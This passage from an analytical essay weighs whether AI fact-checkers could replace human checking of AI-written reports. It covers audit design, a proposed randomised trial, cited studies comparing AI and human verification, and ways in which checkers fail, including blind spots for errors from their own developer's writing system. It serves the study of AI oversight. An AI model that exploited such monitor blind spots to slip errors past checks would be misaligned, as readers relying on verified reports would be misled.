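Random audits should therefore continue after readers stop checking by hand. Suppose an organisation audits 50 passed claims a month and its auditors catch half of the errors. If *p* had risen from 0.74 to 7.4 per cent, the next audit would have about an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one error, compared with 17 per cent if nothing had changed. One error should prompt a larger audit, and two or three would be a good reason to bring back the hand check. Eigner and colleagues recommend keeping the results with the exact claims, the chosen readings of them and a record of who decided what. Auditors need this to tell whether the checker made a mistake or checked a different claim from the one in the report.

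### A trial of machines, people and both

None of these tests shows whether dropping the human check leads to worse decisions. A decisive trial would take reports written for real requests, such as council briefings, and randomly assign each one to one of three groups. In the first, software checks the report and the reader acts on whatever passes. In the second, people check it without AI help. In the third, people and software both check it, and the people record their verdicts on the main claims before they see the software's.

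A separate panel that doesn't know how each report was checked would then look for errors and omissions and judge which could have changed the decision. If an error could hurt someone, the panel should finish before anybody acts on the report. The trial should also count the hours spent and the correct claims wrongly rejected.

Several published studies have parts of this design. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of extracting data from 63 studies within six ongoing systematic reviews. In one group, older Claude models extracted the data and a person verified it. In the other, people did all the work. Across 9,341 data items, the error rate was 9.0 per cent with AI and 11.0 per cent without it. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5 and 2.7 per cent, and using AI saved a median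 of 41 minutes per study. Omissions were the most common error in both groups, so a trial that checked only the claims in a report would miss a large share of the errors. The study had no machine-only group, so it did not measure what the human check added.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared a system called otto-SR, working alone, with the usual method, in which two people work on each review. Otto-SR found 96.7 per cent of the relevant studies among 32,357 citations, while the people found 81.7 per cent, with almost the same rate of false alarms. In extracting 4,495 data points, otto-SR was right 93.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.7 per cent for the people.

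The system then redid 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews, in two days. According to a second abstract with the same title, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and the new analyses changed whether a result was statistically significant in three reviews. But two people verified the system's work before those analyses, so this part of the study doesn't show what would have happened without human checking.

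The standard for replacing people can be higher than the standard people meet. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, a review, says that a tool must find 99 per cent of relevant studies to replace human screening, and that none does so consistently. Neither otto-SR nor the people it was compared with reached 99 per cent. A threshold that high makes sense if missing a study would do serious harm, but human screening then falls short too.

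The study closest to a three-way trial is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which compared verdicts on 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written for users. In the combined methods, the AI decided alone when its confidence was above 62 per cent, and people judged the other 280 sentences.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
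| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

People who could see the evidence judged 15 per cent of the sentences and removed more than a quarter of the AI's wrong verdicts. Judging from the figures, the AI was also wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it did not pass to people, or nearly 8 per cent. A policy of asking people only when the AI is unsure can't catch those errors.

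The benefit also changed as the people got better. In a later round, a typical person working alone was right 82.7 per cent of the time, and seeing the AI's evidence no longer helped. When the researchers also showed its reasoning, verdict and confidence, people did worse than they did alone. The participants were online workers who weren't chosen for fact-checking skill, and no real decision depended on their answers. An expert with something at stake might therefore add more.

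Small trials can look reassuring but provide very little evidence. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a randomised trial in which accuracy was 100 per cent both with a language model (9 of 9 results correct) and without one (11 of 11). Nine correct results out of nine are compatible with a true error rate of up to 28 per cent.

A trial that could settle the question has to be much larger. Suppose that about 2.5 per cent of claims contain a major error, as in Gartlehner and colleagues' AI-assisted group, and that readers would accept a machine-only check if it raised that rate by at most half a percentage point. If the two methods are equally good, the trial would need about 12,000 claims per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the machine-only check is within that margin. Because errors cluster within reports, the actual number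 would be higher. At $30 a claim, the panel's work would cost at least $360,000 per group, which is a lot for a university team but little for a large AI company.

### What would count against replacement?

If remaining errors stopped falling as models improved, readers would have less reason to expect to stop checking soon. The evidence so far is thin but mostly shows improvement. The last column of the table gives the share of all verdicts that were wrong, including false alarms. The HALLMARK figures are calculated from Kim and colleagues' detection and false alarm rates.

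| Test | Older models | Newer models | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Bench, same checker | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | 16.6% → 12.8% |
| HALLMARK, without lookups | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 28% → 23% |
| *SciTrue*, development set | Earlier mix of models | GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 added | 6.5% → 3.8% |

None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of December 2026. On HALLMARK, GPT-5.4 raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5.1 but missed more bad references (23 per cent against 16), so the newer model would have been worse for a reader mainly concerned about misses. *SciTrue* also fixed a bug before measuring the higher score, so the new models may not account for all of the gain.

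They attribute most of the remaining errors to the limits of the benchmark. If they are right, scores on it will soon stop rising even if checkers keep improving. Independent experts would have to re-judge a sample of the remaining errors, and a sample of the claims where the checker and the label agree, to tell whether a plateau comes from the checkers or from bad labels.

Automated checkers could keep improving even if the underlying models stopped, because a checker's accuracy also depends heavily on its design. When GPT-5.5 assessed the papers in a single step, it passed about 30 per cent of the bad claims in 60 papers. FactReview, using the same model, passed about 7 per cent. FactReview's last step uses a fixed program to turn the collected evidence into a status for each claim. When a language model applied the same rules to the same evidence instead, the miss rate on the full set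 rose from 6.8 to 12.4 per cent.

A low average error rate would also mislead if the errors fell mainly on the claims that matter most. There is some evidence of this for AI writers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested whether cited web pages exist and found that high-stakes fields were the most vulnerable to errors. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written conclusions with Cochrane reviews. For each of three deep research systems, at least 55 per cent of the conclusions included a fact that contradicted the review. Those systems ran on older models such as o3, and a Cochrane review can be out of date.

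If half of the claims about drug doses were unsupported, DeepFact-Eval's remaining error rate for those claims would be about 18 per cent instead of 7.4. More encouragingly, FactReview identified 82.1 per cent of the problems in claims central to a paper's contribution, compared with 76.4 per cent of problems overall. But an error in a central claim can still be harmless, so researchers also need to report error rates by how much harm an error would cause.

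Growing overlap between writers and checkers would be harder to notice, because scores on public tests could keep improving. Suppose a new checker misses 10 per cent of planted errors where the old one missed 20, but still misses 20 per cent of the errors in reports from its own developer's writing system. Readers of those reports would gain nothing. To detect this, testers would have to give each new checker natural errors from several writing systems, including the one most closely related to it, and publish a separate miss rate for each. If the miss rate for the most closely related system also fell below 2 per cent, the clerk could stop hand-checking any claim where an error would cost less than about $5,000.
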